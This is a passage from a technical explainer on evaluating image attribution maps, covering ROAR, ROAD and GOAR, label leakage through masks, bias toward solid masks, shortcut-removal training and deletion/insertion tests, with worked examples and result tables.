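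In ROAR, leakage makes a good map look bad, because accuracy stays high even though the map correctly marked the bird. The negative scores that Cai and colleagues studied also make a good map look bad, but in that case the information is in pixels that the mask leaves visible. Leakage is likely to be worst for objects with a distinctive outline. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives megaliths, obelisks and sunglasses as examples. These objects are also close in colour to the fill, so painting over them changes the picture very little.

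### How label information gets through a mask

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) separate what the mask reveals about the label from what the visible pixels reveal. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. When two labels are equally likely, the uncertainty about the label is one bit. If an image shares half a bit with the label, the best possible classifier is right between 75 and 89 per cent of the time, so mutual information can serve as a proxy for the accuracy that ROAR measures.

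Let C be the label, M the mask and x̃ the masked image with its fill. Then

I(x̃; C) = I(C; x̃ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x̃)

where the vertical bar means "given". The left side sets the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. On the right, I(C; x̃ | M) is the label information in the image once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the label information in the mask by itself. Rong and colleagues call I(C; M | x̃) the mitigator. It is what the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the filled image.

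In an example based on theirs, an object lies in the left or right half of a plain white image, and the label is the side. The map is perfect, so the mask covers only the object. With a black fill, the position of the black patch reveals the side, so x̃ contains the full bit of label information. The visible pixels add no information once the mask is known, nor does the mask once x̃ is known. The equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1 − 0, and all of the retrained network's accuracy comes from the mask. With a white fill, the patch blends into the background and x̃ reveals nothing about the side. Learning the mask after seeing x̃ would still reveal the side, so the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 1 − 1.

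A good fill should therefore make the mask hard to infer from the image. The two usually can't be completely independent, because both depend on the label. Rong and colleagues ask instead that they share as little information as possible, and none beyond what the label accounts for.

Leakage has the opposite effect on tests that keep the top-ranked pixels, where high accuracy counts in a method's favour. A useless map could mark the top of the image for one class and the bottom for the other. A retrained network would then predict the label from the position of the visible strip, and the map would get a perfect score.

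### What a network can learn from masks alone

To measure I(C; M) on real data, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. They made the masks with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, using the basic version of each method and the three noise-based variants from ROAR. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images and 10 per cent for guessing.

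A small network trained to detect which pixels of a masked image were original made almost no mistakes when the fill was the mean colour. With this fill, a retrained network can therefore recover the mask from the image, so the mitigator is close to zero.

Rong and colleagues show that the pixel values add little once the mask is known. They conclude that pixel values play little part in the outcome of the test. But the pixels and the mask may carry the same information, in which case the visible pixels alone might have supported a similar accuracy.

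A mask can reveal the label even if it doesn't look like the object. In ROAR, each map normally explains the original network's predicted label, so a scattered mask could encode that prediction in a pattern that no person would recognise. This may be why masks from integrated gradients, which rarely trace a clean outline, were so informative.

High accuracy after the object is removed can also come from the background, rather than from leakage through the mask. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, with the object removed in three versions: covered by a black rectangle, blacked out in silhouette, or covered by a rectangle filled with copies of the background. The networks reached around 40 to 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. They did about as well on the unaltered photographs,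 which contain no masks, so they must have learned something from the backgrounds. An experimenter who finds high accuracy after masking needs a test on masks alone to tell how much of it comes from the mask.

### Hiding the outline with noisy linear interpolation

Rong and colleagues replace the constant fill with noisy linear interpolation, which estimates each hidden pixel from its eight neighbours:

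hidden pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours have values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 and the diagonal ones have 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the estimate is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. When a neighbour is also hidden, its value is another unknown, and the software solves all the equations together. It then adds random noise (standard deviation 0.1) so that a network can't identify a filled pixel by checking whether it fits the formula.

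These fills were much harder for the small detection network to detect. However, Rong and colleagues reported this check for randomly chosen pixels, which mostly have visible neighbours. Interpolation fills a large solid hole with a smooth patch without texture, and the patch's outline may remain easy to see. The check therefore covers the bird-shaped hole least well.

When the half of the pixels ranked highest by the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was replaced, retrained networks reached 75.0 per cent accuracy with the mean colour as the fill and 67.5 per cent with interpolation. A network could work out everything in the interpolated image, except the added noise, from the mean-coloured one, so the gap of 7.5 points must come from the difficulty of telling original pixels from filled ones after interpolation.

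The change also affected how the methods ranked. With the mean colour, the SmoothGrad version was the worst of the four variants of integrated gradients when the top-ranked pixels were replaced first, and the best when the bottom-ranked pixels were replaced first. With interpolation, it was the best in both orders. The table gives rank correlations across all eight methods, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings.

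| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, interpolation | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top first and bottom first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Top first and bottom first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, top first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, bottom first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

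The results in the last two rows are the strongest because they hold on both datasets. With interpolation, testing the original network gives nearly the same ranking as training a new one. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining and call the resulting test ROAD, for Remove and Debias. Evaluating integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD.

The evidence that leakage caused the disagreement between the two removal orders is weaker. On Food-101, interpolation without retraining removed what agreement there was. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were very close together on this dataset, so small differences could reorder them. They also tried a fill from a generative network, which hid the mask even better than interpolation. If leakage were the main cause, this fill should have produced the most agreement, but on CIFAR-10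 the correlation between the two orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The generated fills also had faults, such as new markings on a dog's coat, which may partly explain the low correlations. Some disagreement is also legitimate, because removing the top pixels favors different maps than keeping them does.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies ROAD to three ImageNet classifiers as a check against leakage, but with a "fixed imputer". If this means a constant colour, the check lacks the part of ROAD that hides the mask. Skipping retraining stops a new network from learning what the masks look like, but the masks can still affect an unchanged network's predictions. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that convolutional networks seemed to base predictions on the masking pattern. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI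 Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids holes by starting from an image with a planted feature and using the attribution map to restore pixels from the clean original.

### A better score from a map that knows less

Song, Cha and Seo describe a separate fault in the 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, and hiding the mask doesn't fix it. Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For a given image, blurring a finished attribution map, or applying any other fixed operation that doesn't use the classifier or the data, can't add information about the classifier. If the ROAR score improves anyway, the improvement can't come from added information about the classifier.

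They prove that this can happen with an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant. The map is (2, 1) if the classifier treats pixel 1 as the important pixel and (1, 2) if it treats pixel 2 as the important pixel, and both cases are equally likely. The map therefore reveals which kind of classifier produced it.

ROAR removes the higher-scoring pixel. If that is pixel 1, the label information is gone and a retrained network is right half the time. If it is pixel 2, the label is still visible and the network is always right. The average accuracy is 75 per cent.

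The processing step replaces the two scores with their sum and a slightly smaller number. The sum is always 3, so every map becomes, say, (3, 2.9). The new map is the same for both kinds of classifier and contains no information about either. But ROAR now always removes pixel 1, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent and the ROAR score improves.

The example depends on which values the step produces. If it had produced (2.9, 3), ROAR would always have removed pixel 2, and accuracy would have risen to 100 per cent. The proof shows that a better score doesn't guarantee a more informative map, but it doesn't show that the problem is common.

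Evidence that it is common comes from real images, where ROAR rewards solid masks. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One hid random single pixels, and the other hid one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither used any information about a classifier. These are the accuracies of the retrained networks, in per cent:

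| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

With 90 per cent of the image removed, a random rectangle would beat every attribution method listed in the earlier table of ROAR results for Birdsnap, although the datasets and training differ. Removing scattered pixels leaves some of every part of the bird visible, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird. The rectangle's position also contributes to the gap. A rectangle that covers at least half of an image must cover its centre, because each of its sides must be at least half as long as the image's, and photographers tend to put the bird there.

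Blurring an attribution map makes its masks more solid. Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to maps for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200. A Gaussian filter averages each score with those nearby, and max-pooling replaces each score with the highest one in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal gave 81 comparisons for each filter.

| Test | Better score after max-pooling | Better score after Gaussian blur |
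|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Many of the differences were small, and the 81 comparisons are not independent because they share datasets and maps. Still, the differences were very consistent in direction. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps are already smooth and change little under either filter.

Blurriness also largely predicts how unprocessed methods rank. Song and colleagues measured it by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values in a map, which is low for blurry maps. In a linear fit across methods, total variation accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

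A better ROAR score after blurring might be partly deserved, though, because blurring could remove noise from a map and bring its ranking closer to what the classifier uses. This wouldn't violate the data processing inequality, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings adds no information but usually gives a better estimate than a single reading. The random rectangle is clearer evidence of bias, because it contains no signal for smoothing to recover.

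### Two errors in opposite directions

ROAR underrates a map when its mask leaks the label, because accuracy stays too high after retraining. It overrates a map that produces solid masks, because these lower accuracy even when the map is no better at identifying what the model uses. Suppose that masking a bird with a precise map leaves its outline in grey, and a retrained network reaches 70 per cent accuracy by using the outlines. A random rectangle of the same area might hide most of the bird without leaving an outline, and accuracy might fall to 40 per cent. ROAR would then score the rectangle higher than the precise map.

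Interpolation deals only with leakage, and it may even favour solid masks. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so interpolation restores much of what a scattered mask removes, but inside a solid hole it has few intact pixels nearby to copy from. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside the scores and advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone.

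### GOAR: shifting the image instead of cutting holes

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, propose removing evidence gradually instead of deleting whole pixels. They object that ROAR uses only the order in which pixels are removed. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. A map of (1, 2) matches this difference, unlike a map of (2, 1), but ROAR gives both the same score because a network can tell the images apart until both pixels are removed.

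GOAR treats the attribution map as a direction and subtracts a multiple of it from the image. The subtraction leaves faint traces of the map, which a retrained network could learn to use, so leakage is still possible. To remove the traces, GOAR adds a little noise to the shifted image and cleans it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The experimenter then trains a new classifier and repeats the process with larger shifts. She counts every image misclassified at any shift size, because a large enough shift can make the classes separable again.

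Without the cleaning step, every attribution method scored worse than a random direction, and the retrained networks became sensitive to grid-like patterns that were not in the original images.

Park and colleagues first tested GOAR on artificial data with 64 features, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other. They mixed the true direction with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR gave better scores to directions closer to the true one, while ROAR and ROAD scored them all the same. But the 64 features are equally informative, so no order of removal is better than another, and a tie is correct if the question is which pixels matter most. Park and colleagues accept pixel-wise removal for that purpose.

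On three tabular datasets whose important features were known, GOAR's scores correlated at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.66 with how well each method found those features, while ROAR's correlated at −0.75, −0.63 and −0.87. The image experiments used only MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the important features weren't known. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best in GOAR, whereas integrated gradients came first in Cai and colleagues' tests on small datasets. This may be because a gradient is a direction in which to change an image, while integrated gradients divides the classifier's output among the pixels, and subtracting those shares from pixel values has no obvious meaning.

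The diffusion model also has drawbacks. Cleaning all of CIFAR-10 took three to four minutes on one graphics card, and much larger photographs would take longer. Park and colleagues warn that the model may fail to remove traces that vary slowly across the image. Smooth maps are the most likely to leave such traces, so GOAR could penalise the maps that ROAR favours. Cai and colleagues add that a generative model makes it impossible to control exactly what changes in the image. They also object to any fill, including ROAD's, that differs from the baseline used to compute the attributions, because the scores then describe the effect of a different change from the one the test makes.

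### What this means for training on masked images

A classifier trained on masked images will normally be used on images without masks. If it has learned to recognise birds by bird-shaped grey patches, that rule will fail on unmasked images. Accuracy on held-out masked images won't reveal the problem, because those images contain the same patches. A small network trained to predict labels from the masks alone will reveal it. If that network does much better than chance, the masks carry label information, and the fill determines how much of it is available to the classifier.

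A mask can also preserve the shortcut it was meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by grass and treats everything else as a camel. The maps may mark the grass in cow photographs and very little in camel photographs. Painting the marked areas grey replaces the rule "grass means cow" with "a large grey area means cow", so the network can still ignore the animal. MaskTune's experiment with planted blue squares probably avoided this problem, because the digits stand on a black background and filling the masked areas with zeros leaves no visible hole.

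Filling the masked area by interpolation hides the edges that a grey fill would leave but, like blurring, may leave the area green. When the aim is to hide an object's surroundings, replacing them with the background of another image avoids both problems. Xiao and colleagues placed each object on a background from a randomly chosen class, so that the background no longer predicted the label. A network trained on these images was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on the original photographs, but less accurate on the originals.

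If the mask has to cover the object instead, one option is to train on random masks as well. EVAL-X, a test that Park and colleagues compare with GOAR, measures accuracy with a network trained on images in which each pixel had a 50 per cent chance of being hidden. Random masks are unrelated to the label, so the network can't learn to predict the label from their shape. But this training doesn't prepare the network for large solid holes unless the random masks include some.

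To test whether an attribution map improved training, an engineer should compare it with random masks of similar solidity, not with scattered pixels. MaskTune's comparison with a randomly placed window came closer to this. Another control applies each image's mask to a different image, which keeps the mask shapes but breaks their link to the image content. The engineer should then compare the trained models on unmasked test images from a setting where the shortcut fails.

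## Does the choice of attribution method change what the classifier learns?

The choice of attribution method can change what the next classifier learns, but few experiments isolate the effect. A clean test would keep the training recipe fixed and swap only the attribution method. The closest published comparisons found differences from a fraction of a percentage point to more than ten points, but most also changed something else. None compares masks from integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME under the same recipe.

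### Swapping the maps in a masking recipe

Chen and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the mask, because they varied how they chose the regions to hide in their experiments with CLIP. They used Grad-CAM and LIMA, an attribution method that divides an image into regions and adds them one at a time, searching for the order that restores the classifier's confidence fastest. They also made a counterfactual version of each method, which searches for regions whose removal moves the prediction towards a rival class. SS-CA combines counterfactual LIMA with the mixed fill. The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks trained on 100 or all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

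| Regions hidden | Photographs, 100 classes | Renditions, 100 classes | Photographs, 1,000 classes | Renditions, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.50 | 60.94 | 71.44 | 31.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.04 | 61.21 | 71.57 | 31.72 |
| LIMA | 90.41 | 61.55 | 71.78 | 32.03 |
| Counterfactual Grad-CAM | 89.14 | 60.90 | 71.80 | 32.18 |
| Counterfactual LIMA | 91.14 | 62.59 | 72.35 | 34.77 |

Replacing Grad-CAM with LIMA raised accuracy in every column, but by less than 0.4 points. In the 100-class set, that is about 18 of the 5,000 test photographs. The two counterfactual versions differed more, by about 0.5 to 2.6 points. Chen and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's lower accuracy to its diffuse maps, which can mark parts of the background. But the mixed fill made the largest difference with 1,000 classes, and with 100 classes it also mattered more than either change of attribution method, adding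 another 5.4 points on renditions.

These figures may understate the effect of the attribution method, because only CLIP's final layer could change. They also don't show which features the final layer came to rely on, since paintings and sketches differ from photographs in many ways. The comparison doesn't include hiding randomly chosen regions, so hiding almost any region might have produced the half-point gain from Grad-CAM.

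Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say that any attribution method could supply MaskTune's masks, but they used only a variant of Grad-CAM because it is fast and produces fairly dense maps. (*Group-CAM* (2021) similarly suggests using its own maps to augment training images.) The only alternative they tested was a randomly placed window, which did much worse on the digits with a planted blue square. The windows were between 2 and 14 pixels wide on images 28 pixels wide. If a window is placed uniformly at random, it covers a square in the very corner less than once in 200 images. The experiment therefore compares a method that usually finds the shortcut with one that almost never does, and most real attribution methods would fall between them.

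MaskTune's results on the Background Challenge roughly measure what the new network uses. One test set puts each object on a different background from its own class, and another uses a background from a random class. A network that ignores backgrounds should do equally well on both. Ordinary training scored 89.8 and 75.6 per cent, a gap of 14.2 points, while MaskTune scored 91.1 and 78.6 per cent, a gap of 12.5. Reliance on the background seems to have fallen slightly, but the experiment used only one attribution method, so there is no way to tell whether better maps would have reduced it further.

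*SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference for recipes that hide the lowest-scoring pixels. A ResNet-18 reached 94.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, 92.8 with saliency guided training and 95.1 with SaliencyDecor. But SaliencyDecor also reduces the correlations between the network's internal features, partly through an extra term in the loss, so its gain of 2.3 points over saliency guided training can't be credited to better maps. A network with the decorrelation step alone reached only 81.4 per cent. A higher score could also reflect better use of a shortcut, because CIFAR-10's test images come from the same setting as its training images.

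### Swapping the attribution in a training penalty

Researchers have varied the attribution method more often in penalties than in masks. The penalty experiments test whether lowering a region's attribution score makes the network stop using that region. They don't measure how well a method finds a shortcut, because a person or a program has to mark the region that should matter, as in "right for the right reasons".

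Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), compared several attribution methods and losses. Their preferred loss maximises the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box around the object:

Σ Mᵢ·Φᵢ⁺ / Σ Φᵢ⁺

where M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and Φᵢ⁺ is the attribution score of pixel i with negative values set to zero. They left out LIME and similar methods because training requires the gradient of the attribution score itself, which those methods don't provide.

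They tested three pairs of attribution method and network. An ordinary ResNet-50 used the input multiplied by its gradient. An X-DNN, a variant of ResNet-50 on which integrated gradients takes only one backward pass, used integrated gradients. The third was a B-cos network, whose design lets it express each output as a sum of pixel contributions. On the harder version of Waterbirds, in which bird and background always match during training, the two mismatched groups show whether the network has learned to use the bird. These are Rao and colleagues' accuracies, in per cent, before and after guidance with boxes for 1 per cent of the training images:

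| Attribution | Layer where it is computed | Land birds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, ordinary network | Input | 39.6 → 42.4 | 53.7 → 47.9 |
| Input × gradient, ordinary network | Last convolutional | 39.6 → 56.1 | 53.7 → 60.7 |
| Integrated gradients, X-DNN | Input | 39.8 → 47.0 | 38.6 → 49.2 |
| Integrated gradients, X-DNN | Last convolutional | 39.8 → 42.5 | 38.6 → 54.2 |
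| B-cos contributions, B-cos network | Input | 37.2 → 40.4 | 43.4 → 56.1 |
| B-cos contributions, B-cos network | Last convolutional | 37.2 → 41.0 | 43.4 → 53.1 |

Rao and colleagues call waterbirds on land the worst group, but two of the three unguided networks were less accurate on land birds on water. When the B-cos network was guided at the input, its lowest group accuracy rose by only 3.2 points, from 37.2% to 40.4%, while its accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by 12.7 points.

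The first four rows of the table apply the same formula to two networks, although the table appears to compare integrated gradients with a simpler method. An X-DNN has no bias terms, so doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles its output. The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the line from a zero baseline to the image, and integrated gradients reduces to the input times the gradient. Any difference between the networks in these rows has a cause other than the attribution formula.

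Comparing layers of the same network is more useful. In the ordinary ResNet-50, moving the attribution from the input to the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by about 13 points in both mismatched groups, with the same loss and the same share of marked images. Guidance at the input made the network worse on waterbirds on land. Rao and colleagues found input-level maps for this network noisy and hard to improve, which may explain the failure. But the X-DNN did better with input-level guidance in one group and worse in the other, so the last layer isn't always the better choice. The figures are averages of only two runs before guidance and four after, and in one cell the standard deviation was 10.4 points.

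Switching attribution methods sometimes makes little difference. After the last convolutional layer, a ResNet-50 averages each feature map and applies a linear function, so the gradient is the same at every location in a feature map. Rao and colleagues point out that input × gradient and Grad-CAM therefore give the same attribution map at this layer, except that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. When they guided networks with Grad-CAM on two collections of everyday photographs, the results were accordingly very similar to those with input × gradient.

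They also measured how much of the attribution fell inside the boxes on these photographs. On PASCAL VOC, with guidance at the input, the best share was 55.8 per cent for the ordinary network and 62.3 per cent for the X-DNN. One of the B-cos networks reached 71.7 per cent with a much smaller drop in classification performance, and others went higher with a larger drop. But the training loss directly optimizes this share, and each network's share is computed with its own attribution method. The share therefore measures how well the maps fit the training signal, which is weaker evidence about feature use than accuracy on the mismatched birds.

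*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) used the same network throughout and changed the attribution inside the penalty. It compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad and with three robust versions, which estimate the worst gradient behaviour among images whose irrelevant region has changed slightly. One samples such images at random, one searches for the worst case, and one calculates an upper bound over all such images.

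A simple function shows why the choice of attribution method could matter. Suppose the output is max(0, s − 0.6), where s is the brightness of a shortcut. In a training image with s = 0.5, the plain gradient is 0, so the penalty is 0, but raising s to 0.9 would raise the output by 0.3. If s can vary between 0.3 and 0.7, the gradient is 1 in a quarter of that range and 0 elsewhere. SmoothGrad would penalise roughly the average gradient, which is 0.25, while the maximum is 1.

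The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. The first two datasets contain small images of digits and skin lesions with planted shortcuts, and the other two are real collections of skin lesion and plant images.

| Attribution penalised | Digits | Lesions, planted shortcut | Lesions, real collection | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
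| Plain gradient | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 70.8 ± 7.1 | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 61.9 ± 24.5 |
| Robust, random samples | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Robust, search | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Robust, upper bound | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

Replacing the plain gradient with SmoothGrad changed worst-group accuracy by less than three points on every dataset, well within the variation between runs. On the digits, the upper bound scored more than nine points higher than the plain gradient. On the real lesion images, random sampling had a higher average than the other two robust versions, including the most cautious one.

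Replacing the plain gradient with SmoothGrad raised average accuracy on the real lesion collection from 72.5 to 86.2 per cent. Ghitu and colleagues found that the plain-gradient penalty had made the network insensitive to relevant and irrelevant regions alike. A low attribution score on the shortcut can therefore mean that the network has learned little from any part of the image.

They also measured which features the networks used on Salient ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with marked core and irrelevant features. Their index compares how strongly the network responds to changes in each kind of feature, and higher values mean more reliance on core features. The index was 48.5 without a penalty, 51.6 with the plain gradient, 53.4 with SmoothGrad, 62.4 with random samples and 68.5 with the search. This is the best evidence here that changing the attribution method can change what a network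 uses, although the robust versions also change how far the penalty reaches around each training image.

The method's stated objective penalises the size of the gradient in the irrelevant region, but the formulas for the three approximations measure how much the gradient changes. A network that depended linearly on the shortcut would have a constant gradient, so implementing those formulas alone would not penalise it.

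### When a method finds the shortcut only some of the time

In a masking recipe, the attribution method also has to find the shortcut, and it may succeed in only some images. Suppose a shortcut appears in 95 per cent of class A images and 5 per cent of class B images, and the classes are equally common. Suppose also that masking guided by the attribution method completely hides the shortcut in a share p of the images that contain it.

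A rule that uses only the visible shortcut answers "A" when the shortcut is there and "B" otherwise. It is right for 0.95(1 − p) of class A and 1 − 0.05(1 − p) of class B, so its accuracy on the masked images is

0.5 + 0.45(1 − p)

With no masking, the rule is right 95 per cent of the time. A method with p = 0.8 reduces this to 59 per cent, and one with p = 0.3 only to 81.5 per cent. The network trained with the second method can therefore classify many more training images correctly using the shortcut alone, so training pushes it less towards learning the object.

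Even the better method leaves the shortcut as reliable as before wherever it remains visible. With 1,000 images per class and p = 0.8, it remains visible in 190 images of class A and 10 of class B, so 95 per cent of the images showing it still belong to class A. A network can learn the object for most images and keep using the shortcut for the rest. When the two conflict in a later photograph, the prediction depends on which the network weights more heavily.

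If the network can recognise the hole that the mask leaves, it can answer "A" whenever it sees either the shortcut or the hole, and this rule is again 95 per cent accurate whatever the value of p. This assumes that holes appear only where the shortcut was. If the method cuts a similar hole in every image, the presence of a hole carries no information, although its position or shape still might.

The calculation doesn't apply to penalties in the same way, because penalizing a shortcut in a few images can reduce its weight in all of them. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiments on digits, the upper-bound version kept its worst-group accuracy as they reduced the share of images with marked regions, until that share reached zero. The plain gradient version got worse quickly.

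### Region shape, size and sign

p is the share of images in which the shortcut is gone, which can differ greatly from the share of the shortcut's pixels that a method hides. If the shortcut is a blue square of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background, one method might mark the whole square in 80 per cent of images and miss it in the rest, so p = 0.8 and the shortcut rule gets 59 per cent. Another might mark each of the 16 pixels with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others. Both hide 80 per cent of the blue pixels on average, but the second hides all 16 in only 0.8¹⁶, or about 3 per cent, of images. If a single blue pixel is enough to recognise the square, the shortcut rule still gets about 94 per cent with the second method.

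Methods that score connected regions, such as LIME with superpixels, work better than methods with scattered scores for removing a compact shortcut. This advantage disappears if a superpixel covers both the shortcut and part of the object, because the mask then removes both. Coarse Grad-CAM cells can cause the same problem.

Two methods that rank an image's regions identically can also produce masks of different sizes, because the area above a threshold such as MaskTune's depends on how the scores are distributed. If an experimenter applies the same threshold to every method, a difference in accuracy may come from how much of the image each mask hides.

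Signed scores can have the same effect here as in the brown coat example. If the map explains the true label, masking the highest signed scores can remove the shortcut from class A but leave it in class B. If the method finds every positive instance, the shortcut remains only in 5 per cent of class B images. It then indicates B instead of A, and a rule that answers "B" when the shortcut is present and "A" otherwise gets 52.5 per cent. Ranking by absolute score would hide the shortcut in both classes and leave this rule at 50 per cent.

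The reversed rule adds little to overall accuracy, but it is always right when the shortcut is visible. MaskTune avoids some of this problem by explaining the highest-scoring class, because the mask can then hide the shortcut in images of class B that the first network misclassifies as A.

### Controls for a fair comparison

To compare integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME as mask generators, an experimenter should train one initial classifier per random seed and compute all three attribution maps from it. The maps should explain the same class, and the masks should hide the same share of each image with the same fill. LIME and KernelSHAP should also use the same superpixels. The experimenter can then repeat the comparison with each method's best settings to decide which method to use in practice.

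Each method needs its own random control, because the methods produce masks of different shapes. Moving each mask to a random position within its image keeps its area and shape but makes its position independent of the image's content. Swapping masks between images tests whether each mask is specific to its image. If the shortcut always sits in the same corner, as in MaskTune's digits, a mask from another image of the same class will usually hide it too. Success would then show only that the method found the right corner for the class, so a stronger test would put the shortcut in a different place in every image.

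Swapping masks between images of the same class preserves any label information in the mask shapes, while swapping them between classes removes it. Running both tests helps separate the effect of hiding the right pixels from the effect of label information leaking through the mask shapes.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. If worst-group accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of four runs has a standard error of 5 × √(2/4), or about 3.5 points. A true difference of 3 points would be too small to detect reliably. With 22 runs per method, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. Starting all methods from the same initial classifiers and comparing them seed by seed can reduce the number of runs needed. LIME and KernelSHAP also need repeats with different random masks.

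The final test should use unmasked images in which the shortcut is reversed, so that it appears in 5 per cent of class A and 95 per cent of class B. A network that follows the original shortcut would score 5 per cent, and one that recognises the object would keep its usual accuracy. But a network that has learned the reversed rule from one-sided masking would score 95 per cent without using the object. A second test set, with the shortcut in half the images of each class, would detect this, because both the original and the reversed rule would score only 50 per cent. The results should include accuracy for each class with and without the shortcut, as well as the averages.

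Neither test set should influence the choice of settings, so Rao and colleagues removed the mismatched birds from their validation images. Tuning on those birds would have given the experimenters information about the test.

When the shortcut is planted, the experimenter can also measure p directly by counting the images in which the mask covers the shortcut completely. If two methods have different values of p but their networks do equally well on the reversed test, the difference in the maps didn't matter for that recipe. If p is the same but the results differ, she should look at what else the masks removed. She can also measure how much each new network still uses the shortcut by adding it to test images and recording the change in the output.

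LIME's computation is less of an obstacle on a small dataset. For 2,000 images with a planted shortcut, at 1,000 masked copies per map, LIME would need two million classifier runs per seed.

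## What can be learned by deleting pixels without retraining?

Deletion and insertion tests hide parts of an image and record the classifier's output. They do not retrain the classifier, so the results apply to the same network that the attribution map is meant to explain.

The deletion test hides the pixels of one image in order of attribution, highest first, and the insertion test starts with all of them hidden and restores them in the same order. After each step, the experimenter records the classifier's score for the label it gave the original image. If d is the number of pixels and Tₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked ones, the areas under the two curves are

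deletion area = (1/d) × Σ f(x with Tₖ hidden)  
insertion area = (1/d) × Σ f(x with only Tₖ visible)

where the sums run from k = 1 to d. A good ranking gives a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow a common convention: they use black as the fill for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion, then subtract the deletion area from the insertion area.

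As an example, the table lists the score after each of the three steps for the classifier that recognises a cow by its head (patch 1) or by both halves of its hindquarters (patches 2 and 3).

| Ranking | Deletion scores | Deletion area | Insertion scores | Insertion area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
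| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME all rank the head first and tie the other two patches, so all three get the best result, 0.67. The tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't determine whether the head's score should be 1, 2/3 or 3/4.

Deletion alone doesn't distinguish the first two rankings, because the head and the hindquarters are redundant. Møller and colleagues state that, with the same fill, the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area. This is true of the deletion curve in their formula, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, but not of the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked first. In the table, the first two rankings have equal deletion areas but different insertion areas.

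### When the classifier reacts to the fill

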